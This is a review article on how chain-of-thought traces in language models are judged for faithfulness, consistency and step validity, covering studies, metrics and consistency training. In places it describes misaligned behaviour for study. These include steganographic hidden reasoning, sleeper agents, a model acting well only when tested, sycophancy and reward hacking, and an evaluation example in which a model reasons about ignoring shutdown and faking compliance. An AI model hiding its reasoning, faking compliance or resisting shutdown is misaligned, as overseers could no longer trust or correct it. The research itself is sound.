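# Faithfulness, consistency and step validity in language models' chain-of-thought reasoning

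## Three properties of written reasoning and how they differ

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or just a trace, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers judge traces by several standards but often mix them up. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Internal consistency means that the parts of the trace do not contradict each other and that the reasoning leads to the answer given. Step validity means that each step follows from the question and the earlier steps by correct inference, calculation or fact.

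A language model produces text one token at a time, and everything already written influences the next token. The answer comes after the trace, so the trace can help the model reach it, much as scratch paper helps a person. The trace can also look to a reader like an account of how the model reached the answer, but it can do either of these without the other.

Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples, each with its steps written out, before a question, and the model imitated the format. This gave Google's PaLM 540B model the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. In one control experiment, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content. In another, it wrote the steps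 after the answer. Neither did much better than asking for the answer directly, so the steps apparently need to have content and come before the answer. The paper describes the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but notes that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remains an open question.

Reasoning models write a long trace without any examples to imitate because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such method. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when an automatic check found its final answer correct and when it put its reasoning between the right tags, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer.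 According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), training on such "verifiable rewards", which come from a simple fixed function instead of another large model, then became a prevailing method.

### What it takes to judge each property

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an explanation as faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper covers explanations of model predictions in general, including heat maps that highlight the supposedly important words of an input. To judge faithfulness, an observer needs to access the model's internal computation or change something in the question or the trace and see what happens to the answer.

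Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, nobody can compile a reference set of faithful explanations to train or test against. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject using correct answers to score explanations, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as open to assessment as explanations of right ones, and reference answers bias the score towards what people think the model should have done.

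They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any readable explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model's computation. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanations are for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

Researchers have not settled what counts as a model's "reasoning process" or when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on unstated assumptions, for instance that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful in general, because a program that multiplies and one that adds repeatedly can get the same results by different methods.

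Internal consistency is much easier to check than faithfulness, because anyone with the transcript can compare the reasoning with the answer. Santano (2026) separates the two on this basis in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, since the experiments that detect unfaithfulness cannot be run on a transcript after the fact. Santano sorts inconsistencies into six types and counts a transcript as consistent if a line of thought connects the reasoning to the answer. Santano describes this as "explicitly not a correctness check". Hedging and exploring several options before settling on one do not count as inconsistency. A one-letter answer after a long deliberation is also consistent if the deliberation reached that letter. By the same standard, a trace that contains a wrong figure, flags it and replaces it is consistent.

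The transcript a researcher sees may not be the model's reasoning trace. Santano received only summaries of the reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a consistency check could test only those summaries.

Judging step validity requires the transcript and knowledge of the subject. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) identifies two main definitions in the work it surveys. In mathematics and logic, a step is valid if it is correct, meaning that its calculations are accurate and its conclusion follows from the premises. For questions about facts and common sense, researchers more often ask whether the earlier steps entail the new one or, more weakly, whether the new step avoids contradicting them. The weaker test is close to internal consistency. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks where the subject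 allows them, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. It accepts a judge with a scoring rubric as a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

### One sum, several traces

Suppose a customer buys 12 pens at £3 each and has a voucher for £6 off. The correct total is £30. Here are four traces that a model might write.

- **Trace A:** 12 × 3 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30.
- **Trace B:** 12 × 3 = 38. 38 − 6 = 32. Answer: 32.
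- **Trace C:** 12 × 3 = 38. 38 − 6 = 32. Answer: 30.
- **Trace D:** 12 × 3 = 38. 38 − 8 = 30. Answer: 30.

Every step of trace A is correct. Trace B has one invalid step, the multiplication. The subtraction after it is valid, since 38 − 6 is 32, and the answer matches the working, so the trace is internally consistent. It may well be faithful too. If the model did compute 38 for the product and then used that number in the subtraction, trace B accurately records the computation, including the mistake.

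Trace C has the same working, but the answer is 30. A reader can see that 32 and 30 differ without checking the multiplication. Something outside the written steps must have produced the 30, so the trace cannot be faithful all the way through, but the text doesn't show what produced it. The model may have computed the right product internally. It may also have picked up the number from elsewhere in the prompt, or produced it by chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a pattern of this kind as silent error correction. In their illustration, a model works out the long side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without mentioning the change, so a reader who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer.

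In trace D, the product is wrong and the £6 discount has become £8, but the two errors cancel. The trace is internally consistent and its answer is correct, so checking the answer, or whether it matches the working, would not reveal the errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA 137B had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right answer by coincidence. That is a small sample of fairly easy problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

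A reward that depends only on the final answer gives traces A, C and D the same score and penalises only B. The kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore does not select directly for any of the three properties. It might still improve them indirectly, for example if sound reasoning is the most reliable way to reach correct answers.

Trace A looks like the easy case, but it has a problem of its own. Add a line to the question: "A friend worked it out as £30." One model ignores the line, multiplies, subtracts and writes trace A. Another model copies the 30 and fills in some working that leads there, and it also writes trace A, character for character. The trace is faithful for the model that calculated and unfaithful for the model that copied, because in the copying model the multiplication had no part in producing the answer. No amount of reading will tell them apart. An experiment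 might: change the friend's figure to £32 and see whether the answer moves. (Strictly, that shows what the model does with a hint of £32, and what it did with the original £30 remains an inference, though a fairly safe one.)

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model copied its answer from a hint. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic, but an analysis of its internals found that the written steps had little influence on the answer. An expert reader might have noticed the bad arithmetic. If the hint is correct, however, the arithmetic can be flawless, and a reader can't tell from the text that the model copied the answer.

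The table sets out the combinations. Trace E, which has A's working followed by the answer 32, covers the one that is still missing.

| Trace | Working | Answer | Answer correct? | Steps valid? | Internally consistent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes if the model calculated; no if it copied a hint |
| B | 12 × 3 = 38; 38 − 6 = 32 | 32 | No | No | Yes | Yes if the model really miscalculated; no if the 32 came from elsewhere |
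| C | 12 × 3 = 38; 38 − 6 = 32 | 30 | Yes | No | No | In part at most, since something unwritten produced the 30 |
| D | 12 × 3 = 38; 38 − 8 = 30 | 30 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes if the model made both errors; no if it had the 30 first and fitted the working to it |
| E | 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | 32 | No | Yes, up to the answer | No | In part at most, since something unwritten produced the 32 |

The entry for E depends on whether the checker counts the answer line as a step. If so, the checker will call that line invalid, and every mismatch between working and answer will also be a failure of step validity. The last column is the only one a reader cannot fill in from the question and the trace. A mismatch between working and answer limits how faithful a trace can be, but a match shows very little about whether the trace is faithful.

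### Correctness, plausibility, completeness and grounding

Correctness is a property of the answer. Traces A, C and D have correct answers and B does not, a pattern that poorly matches the other columns.

Plausibility is how convincing a trace looks to a reader, regardless of what produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show how far plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The system explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the wrong answers. Yet the highlights contain no information about which words mattered to the model, so better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees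 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

Completeness is whether the trace mentions every factor that influenced the answer. If a model does the pen calculation but also gives some weight to the friend's figure, Trace A is accurate but incomplete. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a popular experiment, the hint test, confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Researchers add a cue to the question and label the trace unfaithful if the model follows the cue without mentioning it. But a model's computation is spread over many parts working in parallel, so any prose account of it has to be selective. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an omission alone does not prove a trace unfaithful, though they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

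Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, but they don't require a one-to-one match between text and computation. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines faithfulness more strictly, as an accurate representation of every cognitive step. METR calls this "a very high bar" and doubts that most safety analyses need it. It prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning.

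"Incomplete" seems the fairer description of the trace from the model that used both the calculation and the friend's figure, but it is too mild for the copying model's trace. That trace omits the hint and also presents a multiplication as the source of the answer, when the multiplication had no effect on it.

Grounding is agreement between a text and the source documents that the model received. The £8 in trace D is a grounding error as well as an invalid step, because the question gives the discount as £6. A grounded trace can still be false. If the prompt includes an out-of-date price list with pens at £2, a trace that uses £2 is grounded but wrong about the shop's current price.

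### Other things that papers call faithfulness

Research on hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements, often uses "faithfulness" to mean grounding. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the literature on reasoning traces most commonly defines it more broadly, as logical consistency between the text and the question or the previous steps. This definition covers grounding and step validity but not the model's computation. They list accuracy about the model's internal reasoning as the alternative meaning. The use of "hallucination" also varies. Most authors apply it both to nonsensical text and to text that departs from its source, but some use it only for the latter. When a paper reports that a method reduces hallucination and improves faithfulness, both findings may therefore come from the same measurement.

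*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" and "consistency" in quite different senses. Its "intra-chain faithfulness" concerns the logical links between steps and the correctness of the content. Sun and colleagues measure it by cutting a trace at some point, having a model write an alternative continuation with a deliberate flaw, and asking a model which continuation is better. Their "CoT-to-answer consistency" is the estimated probability that the trace leads to the correct answer. Under these definitions, trace B ought to do badly on both measures, though it is internally consistent and possibly a perfect record of what the model did. Trace A ought to do well on both even when the model copied it from a hint. The scores may still be useful for picking out good solutions, which is their intended purpose.

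In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a judge scores each trace from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, and also scores its utility, coherence and factuality. The judge's inputs include the problem, the trace and the reference answer. None of these is evidence about the model's computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg specifically warn against using the reference answer.

The definition that Barez and colleagues use differs more deliberately. It requires a faithful trace to reflect the model's decision process and also to be sound reasoning, so trace B cannot be faithful even if it records the model's error exactly. One argument for this definition is that a doctor who relies on a model's explanation wants it to be good medicine as well as a true account. But an engineer looking for the source of an error wants an accurate record of the faulty reasoning, which trace B may provide, and this definition leaves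 no word for such a record. Nwadike and colleagues keep faithfulness and correctness separate, noting that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. However, they include consistency in validity. They call a trace valid when its steps are correct and also consistent with one another and with the conclusion, so trace E would be invalid because of its last line.

### Four meanings of consistency

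"Consistency" has at least as many meanings, and the pen question can separate them. Internal consistency concerns one trace and its answer.

Cross-question consistency concerns the answers to different but logically related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this self-consistency and give it a general form. Let R be a relation between inputs and S the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The consistency score is

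φ = 1[R → S] − 1,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails. So φ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. If R is "the same question in different words", S is "the same answer". Other relations call for a matching change in the answer: with 24 pens and £12 off, the total should double to £60. A model that answers 32 to the original question and 64 to the doubled one passes this test and is wrong both times. A model that gives one fixed answer to everything would pass every rewording test, and Pres and colleagues accordingly want training to combine the consistency score with an ordinary measure of performance, to rule out such trivial solutions.

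The copying model is inconsistent because its answer changes with the friend's figure while the sum stays the same. Each trace may look tidy, so only comparing its responses across prompts exposes the problem. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers towards what a user seems to believe, in the same way.

Answer stability is the share of repeated samples of one question in which the model gives its most common answer. Suppose five samples of the pen question produce trace A twice and traces B, C and D once each. The answer is 30 in four of the five, so stability is 80%. Only two of the five traces have valid steps throughout, and the four that answer 30 show three different sets of working. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes consistent outputs from a stable process, and cites earlier work in which larger models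 had consistent outputs without a stable process.

Majority voting is a method for getting better answers, and it is what "self-consistency" most often refers to. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it under that name. They sample m traces with answers a₁ to aₘ and return the most common answer:

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a].

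Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In the five samples above, it returns 30, and traces C and D contribute as much to that result as each copy of trace A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook that still uses the name self-consistency, explains why voting works. If each independent sample has a better than one-half chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. Even a model that is right 30% of the time can benefit if its wrong answers are scattered, because the correct answer only has to be the most common one. If a model tends to make the same mistake, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

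*DeepSeek-R1* uses "consistency" in yet another sense. Besides "self-consistency" for voting, it describes a "language consistency" reward, which is the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language. DeepSeek added this reward to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese. Trace B, which is in English, would earn the full reward.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use "self-consistency" to mean agreement among a model's own outputs, such as its answers before and after an edit to the input. They argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure only this agreement.

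## Whether consistency can stand in for faithfulness

Researchers who test faithfulness often add a word to the question, suggest an answer or plant a mistake in the trace, and then compare the new answer with the old one or with what the model wrote. Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these comparisons examines the process inside the model.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

A 2023 test by Atanasova and colleagues is typical. A helper model inserts a few words into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the inserted words, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. This verdict is based only on outputs, namely two answers and an explanation. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that it can also be wrong, because the insertion might make the model rely on another part of the question, in which case the explanation would be right to omit the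 inserted words.

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency a necessary but not sufficient test for faithfulness. It is not sufficient because different parts of a model may produce its answers and its explanations, and training could have taught both parts to give matching text. Their extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden harmful behaviour whose outputs look consistent.

Passing a test is also only provisional, because the model might contradict itself after the next edit. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a police interrogation, where a suspect may keep a story straight for hours before slipping. They would prefer a test closer to a lie detector, which picks up signals that the suspect cannot easily suppress.

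They also compared the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 100% on the test that suggests an answer and 0% on the test that plants a mistake, because it hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the edit. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the first test and of unfaithfulness in the second.

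One of these tests could be measuring faithfulness correctly even though they disagree, but it is hard to tell which one without a reference set of faithful explanations. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes it as unclear whether current metrics measure faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower.

### CC-SHAP: comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

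Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which needs no specially edited questions. It compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that the input words that matter for a prediction should also matter for its explanation, and they too called this necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

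The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the members of a team. Here the team members are the input tokens and the payoff is the probability that the model gives to its output. The Shapley value of token j is

φⱼ = (1/N) Σ_S [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)] / C(N−1, |S|).

N is the number of input tokens, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j. val(S) is the probability of the output when the model receives only the tokens in S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S that leave out j. φⱼ is the average amount by which token j raises the probability when added to a subset of the other tokens.

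The pen question shows how the measure works. This example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, divides the input into two pieces, the sum itself and the line "A friend worked it out as £30."

1. **Find each piece's contribution to the answer.** Suppose the probability of answering 30 is 0.1 with neither piece, 0.5 with the sum alone, 0.7 with the friend's line alone and 0.9 with both. The friend's line adds 0.6 on its own and 0.4 when the sum is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The sum adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.
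2. **Turn the contributions into ratios.** Divide each value by the total of the absolute values. The friend's line gets 0.625 and the sum gets 0.375. A piece that lowered the probability would keep its minus sign.
3. **Do the same for the explanation.** An explanation has many tokens, so calculate the ratios for each one and average them. Suppose the average is 0.1 for the friend's line and 0.9 for the sum.
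4. **Compare the two profiles.** CC-SHAP is one minus the cosine distance between them, which gives a score from −1 to 1. Here the score is about 0.61. If the answer had depended on the friend's line for only 0.05 and on the sum for 0.95, the score would be above 0.99.

The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so for real questions Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of subsets. The measure still takes about four minutes per question, but it gives similar scores on repeated runs. Scores from the older tests vary a good deal because the model words its explanation differently each time.

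For chains of thought on e-SNLI, the 11 models' average scores were low, ranging from −0.11 to 0.18, so the words that influenced the answers had little relation to those that influenced the explanations. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, while the Falcon models showed no clear pattern. Larger models were not reliably more or less consistent.

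Parcalabescu and Frank class CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one that comes a step closer to the model's workings. It shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the model did with them. If a model had memorised the pen question and its answer during training, its answer would still depend on every number, as a calculating model's would, because removing any of them would stop the question matching the memorised one. If both models wrote trace A, they could both get a high score, though only one of them did the multiplication. Looking inside the model would not settle everything either, because, as Parcalabescu and Frank note, nobody has established how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

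They do maintain that similar contributions are necessary for faithfulness. That seems too strong if it means a score near 1. A trace about pens has to use the word "pens", but the answer would still be £30 if the question were about pencils. The word contributes to the trace but hardly at all to the answer, which lowers the score of even a fully faithful trace.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test such measures by changing what a model treats as fact. In their main experiments, they do this by supplying new facts in the prompt. One version of the model treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A useful measure should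 give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

CC-SHAP scored the faithful chain-of-thought explanation higher in 49% to 60% of pairs on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used analogies between cities and countries, the figure was 32% with one model and 94% with another. The edits worked badly on that task, so neither figure is strong evidence. None of the seven measures beat chance for every model and task. The models were small, and Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits instead of letting the models produce them. Still, the results give little reason to use a CC-SHAP score as a substitute for faithfulness.

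### What a faithful trace has to agree with

Whether faithfulness requires consistency depends on which things have to be consistent. The kind most likely to be required is agreement between the trace and the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. On that definition, a faithful trace has to agree with the model's behaviour to some extent.

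Take the model that copied its friend's £30 and wrote trace A. According to the trace, the total comes from multiplying the pens by their price, so 24 pens with the same £6 voucher should cost £66. If the model still answers £30, the trace gave the wrong account of what the answer depended on. (One such failure is not quite proof. The new question could have set off a different computation, or the model could have picked an unlikely token by chance. A regular pattern of failures is much harder to explain away.)

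A trace can be faithful even if its steps contradict each other. Suppose a model calculates the cost of the pens in two ways internally, gets £38 from one and £36 from the other, and carries both figures forward before settling on £30. A faithful trace would give the cost as £38 in one line and £36 in the next, because the model used both figures. Deleting the £38 would make the trace more consistent but less faithful.

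Lyu and colleagues, in a survey cited by Parcalabescu and Frank, point out that when an explanation looks implausible, either it is unfaithful or the model doesn't reason as people do. A contradiction between steps leaves the same two possibilities open, and a reader can't tell from the text which is true.

A mismatch between the working and the answer, as in trace C, is more serious. But even that shows only that the trace leaves something out, not that the written steps are false. The model may really have computed 38 and then 32 before something else changed the answer.

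Parcalabescu and Frank's argument also contains a tension. They point out that a model could use the same parameters while giving contradictory answers. If faithfulness depends on the answer and the explanation coming from the same process, then contradictory outputs don't rule it out. Inconsistency would then be evidence of unfaithfulness, sometimes strong evidence, but faithfulness would not strictly require consistency.

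### When the answer depends on the trace alone

Another proposed stand-in for faithfulness is causal. If the trace really is the reasoning, the answer ought to depend on it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, draws this as a diagram:

question → trace → answer

In some cases the question affects the model's answer only through the trace, so the answer depends on the trace alone. nostalgebraist argues that researchers often test for this property because they cannot test for the one people care about, which is whether the trace reflects how the model "actually" reached its answer. Testing for that would require knowing how the model reached it, and interpretability research has explained only some fairly simple computations. Researchers can check whether the answer varies with anything besides the trace without knowing this.

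The property is not necessary for faithfulness, because the causes might be arranged like this:

trace ← hidden reasoning → answer

A capable model may work out the £30 internally before it writes anything, then report both a worked calculation and an answer. Changing the written trace might then leave the answer unchanged, even if the trace accurately describes the internal calculation. The same could happen if the model settled on £30 for some other reason and then made up a plausible derivation. An answer that does not depend on the trace is therefore compatible with both a faithful trace and an unfaithful one.

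This arrangement is most likely on easy questions. On harder ones, nostalgebraist argues, the model needs more successive steps of computation than it can perform while producing one token, so the intermediate results have to pass through the text. The answer should then depend more on the trace. This is one reason why tests that edit the trace can be misleading when a strong model answers easy questions.

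An answer's dependence on the trace is also not sufficient for faithfulness. nostalgebraist gives the example of steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A trace might appear to give reason B for answer A, while its wording encodes a hidden argument based on reason C. If the model answers A because of C, the answer depends entirely on the trace, but a person reading the trace would get the wrong explanation.

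The post originally misdescribed one of the two experiments it discusses, a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that added biasing cues to questions. nostalgebraist wrote that the traces stayed roughly constant while the answers varied, which would show directly that the answers depended on something other than the traces. In fact the traces changed too, and in them the models justified the answer the cue favoured without mentioning the cue. After a reader pointed this out, nostalgebraist added a note calling the account "incorrect/confused", but maintained that the post's main conclusions still held.

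The conclusions survive the correction, but it shows that "trace" is ambiguous in the diagram. The word can mean the literal text or the considerations that the text presents. Suppose the friend's line gives £32, and the model responds by writing trace B, with its 12 × 3 = 38, and answering 32. If "trace" means the literal text, the diagram may hold, because the question produced the text and the text produced the answer. But the friend's figure shaped the text, and a reader who sees only the trace would attribute the answer to a multiplication error. If "trace" means the considerations presented, the diagram fails, because the friend's figure affected the answer and is not among them. This case shows that the literal property is not enough, as steganography does, but it is simpler because it involves no hidden code.

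### Training models to be consistent

If consistency is informative, developers could train for it directly. Pres and colleagues propose this in their 2026 position paper. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it cannot penalise two responses that are fine individually but don't fit together. They would therefore reward the consistency score φ as well. One version of the training goal is to maximise

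L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where L(θ) is the usual measure of performance for a model with parameters θ, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In practice, developers might sample many outputs, keep the consistent ones and train the model on those. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses fit together is often easier than writing the right response, so language models could do much of the judging.

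For chains of thought, they use φ to compare the factor a trace presents as decisive with what the model does. A tester changes that factor in the prompt and runs the model again. The score is 0 if the trace explains the resulting difference and −1 if it doesn't. The copying model would fail if the order changed from 12 pens to 24 and its answer stayed at £30.

The model could escape that penalty either by starting to write that it took the figure from the friend or by starting to multiply. Pres and colleagues call training that fits a model's descriptions to its behaviour "self-description" and training that fits its behaviour to its descriptions "self-alignment". Either would make the trace and the answer more consistent, but only self-description makes the trace a better account of what the model was already doing.

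In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for traces that let a second model predict its answer to a changed version of the question. Some changes removed a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. On one dataset of logical questions, the share of hint-driven answers that the second model could identify from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The false-alarm rate would have been higher if the first model had merely learned to say that every hint influenced it. Training did not require the model to stop following hints. In one example, it reasoned to "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered "no".

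The gains were much smaller when the changes were more general, such as asking the same question about a different entity, with prediction accuracy rising by about 2 points at best. On two of the four datasets in the main experiment, the improvement came from the answers and not the traces, since the second model became better at predicting even when it saw no trace. Hase and Potts also found little improvement for hints that argued against an option, and no transfer between training on hints and training on general changes. Consistency training can apparently make traces more informative about the kinds of influence it covers, but the benefit may not extend to other kinds.

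Consistency training can also make bad behaviour more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to models they had trained to misbehave. The methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, but they reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user persists when the wording changes, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and is more fragile.

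The sycophancy result comes from models that were already systematically sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets often contained the fault. Earlier studies that started from normally behaved models had found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani also found the increase in sycophancy mainly in base models. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, the average change was close to zero. They measured behaviour, not the faithfulness of traces, but the same problem applies to any training that uses a model's own outputs as the standard, because training a model to agree with faulty outputs preserves the fault.

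Pres and colleagues accept that consistency in behaviour or explanations does not guarantee honesty. If people judge the explanations, training may reward persuasive ones. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They reply that a false account becomes harder to keep up as the checks become more varied, and that a model which reliably describes its own behaviour is easier to oversee.

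It is reasonable to expect consistency training to catch falsehoods in a trace that would eventually show up in the model's behaviour, but some may never show up. For example, a model that adds £3 twelve times could write "12 × 3 = 36" and still answer every related question consistently with that trace. Consistency training would then reward the trace even though it misdescribes the model's method.

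## Evidence from reading transcripts

The clearest thing an auditor can find in an old transcript is a mismatch between the trace and the answer. In trace C, for example, the working ends at 32 but the answer is 30. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced such mismatches by asking models a question and then challenging them eight times. They expressed doubt, appealed to experts and suggested wrong answers, but gave no new evidence. A judge model read each trace, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and identified the option the trace had reached.

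Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and then asked once, "Are you sure?" In its trace, it went through the options again and ended with C, the correct answer, but it then answered D. When the model first abandoned a correct answer, its trace still supported that answer in 51% of 67 cases on a general-knowledge set and in 50% of 40 cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. With reasoning mode switched off, the figures were 13% and 15%.

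Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The change looks smaller as a share of all the questions the model first got right. On the general-knowledge set, Qwen3-32B gave in on 12% of these questions with reasoning and 30% without it, so its trace and answer disagreed on roughly 6% and 4% respectively. The main effect of reasoning was to prevent most of the cases in which the model gave in both in its trace and in its answer.

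GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, read 100 of the traces that had apparently stayed correct. It named the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one. A few of the apparent breaks may therefore come from traces that reached no clear conclusion. The text also doesn't show what changed the answer, so Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities the model gave the option letters immediately after the trace. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the cases with a break, so the trace had usually led the model to favor the correct answer, and something later changed it.

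### A scanner for existing transcripts

Comparing two option letters is easy, but comparing a page of deliberation with an open-ended answer takes judgement. Santano's scanner leaves that judgement to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which works through a list of checks and stops at the first one that applies:

1. The answer is missing: **not applicable**.
2. The text does not engage with the question, for example because it only restates it: **absent reasoning**.
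3. The reasoning argues in incompatible directions: **contradictory reasoning**.
4. The reasoning is incoherent but does not openly contradict itself: **apparent confusion**.
5. The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another: **reasoning reversal**.
6. The reasoning raises specific considerations that the answer ignores: **reasoning abandonment**.
7. The reasoning is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer: **perfunctory reasoning**.
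8. None of these applies: **consistent**.

The order matters because one transcript can fit several descriptions, and Santano wanted to stop the judge from defaulting to familiar types such as reversal. Trace C would count as a reversal, while B and D would pass. The check for perfunctory reasoning goes a little beyond consistency because it tests whether the trace could have caused the answer.

Santano validated the scanner on 60 transcripts from InstrumentalEval, a test of behaviours such as power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. The consistent examples were unedited outputs from DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the inconsistent ones, Santano edited the reasoning or the answer to introduce a known fault. In one, a model running a warehouse sorting system reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and perhaps fake compliance, but it accepts the shutdown in the edited answer.

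Overall precision was 0.96, so the scanner raised few false alarms, but recall was only 0.71. It did best on perfunctory reasoning, with a recall of 0.83, and worst on contradictory reasoning, where it labelled none of the five examples correctly. Santano suggests that those examples may have been too subtle, or that contradiction is a matter of degree. In many of its errors, the scanner probably flagged a fault but gave it the wrong type, because 94% of the transcripts it called consistent really were. Recall depended heavily on the judge model, at 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash with the same prompt.

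Santano then planned to scan transcripts from four models, but dropped GPT-5.4 because its output contained no reasoning under the default settings. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, the share of inconsistent transcripts ranged from 0% to 26%:

- On MORU, a set of open-ended moral questions, it was about 1% for DeepSeek and Gemini and 10% for gpt-oss.
- On three sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, it was 12% to 17% for DeepSeek, 2% to 7% for gpt-oss and as high as 26% for Gemini.
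- On Agentic Misalignment, which tests for harmful actions inside a simulated company, it was 0% for all three, but this evaluation had only one sample.

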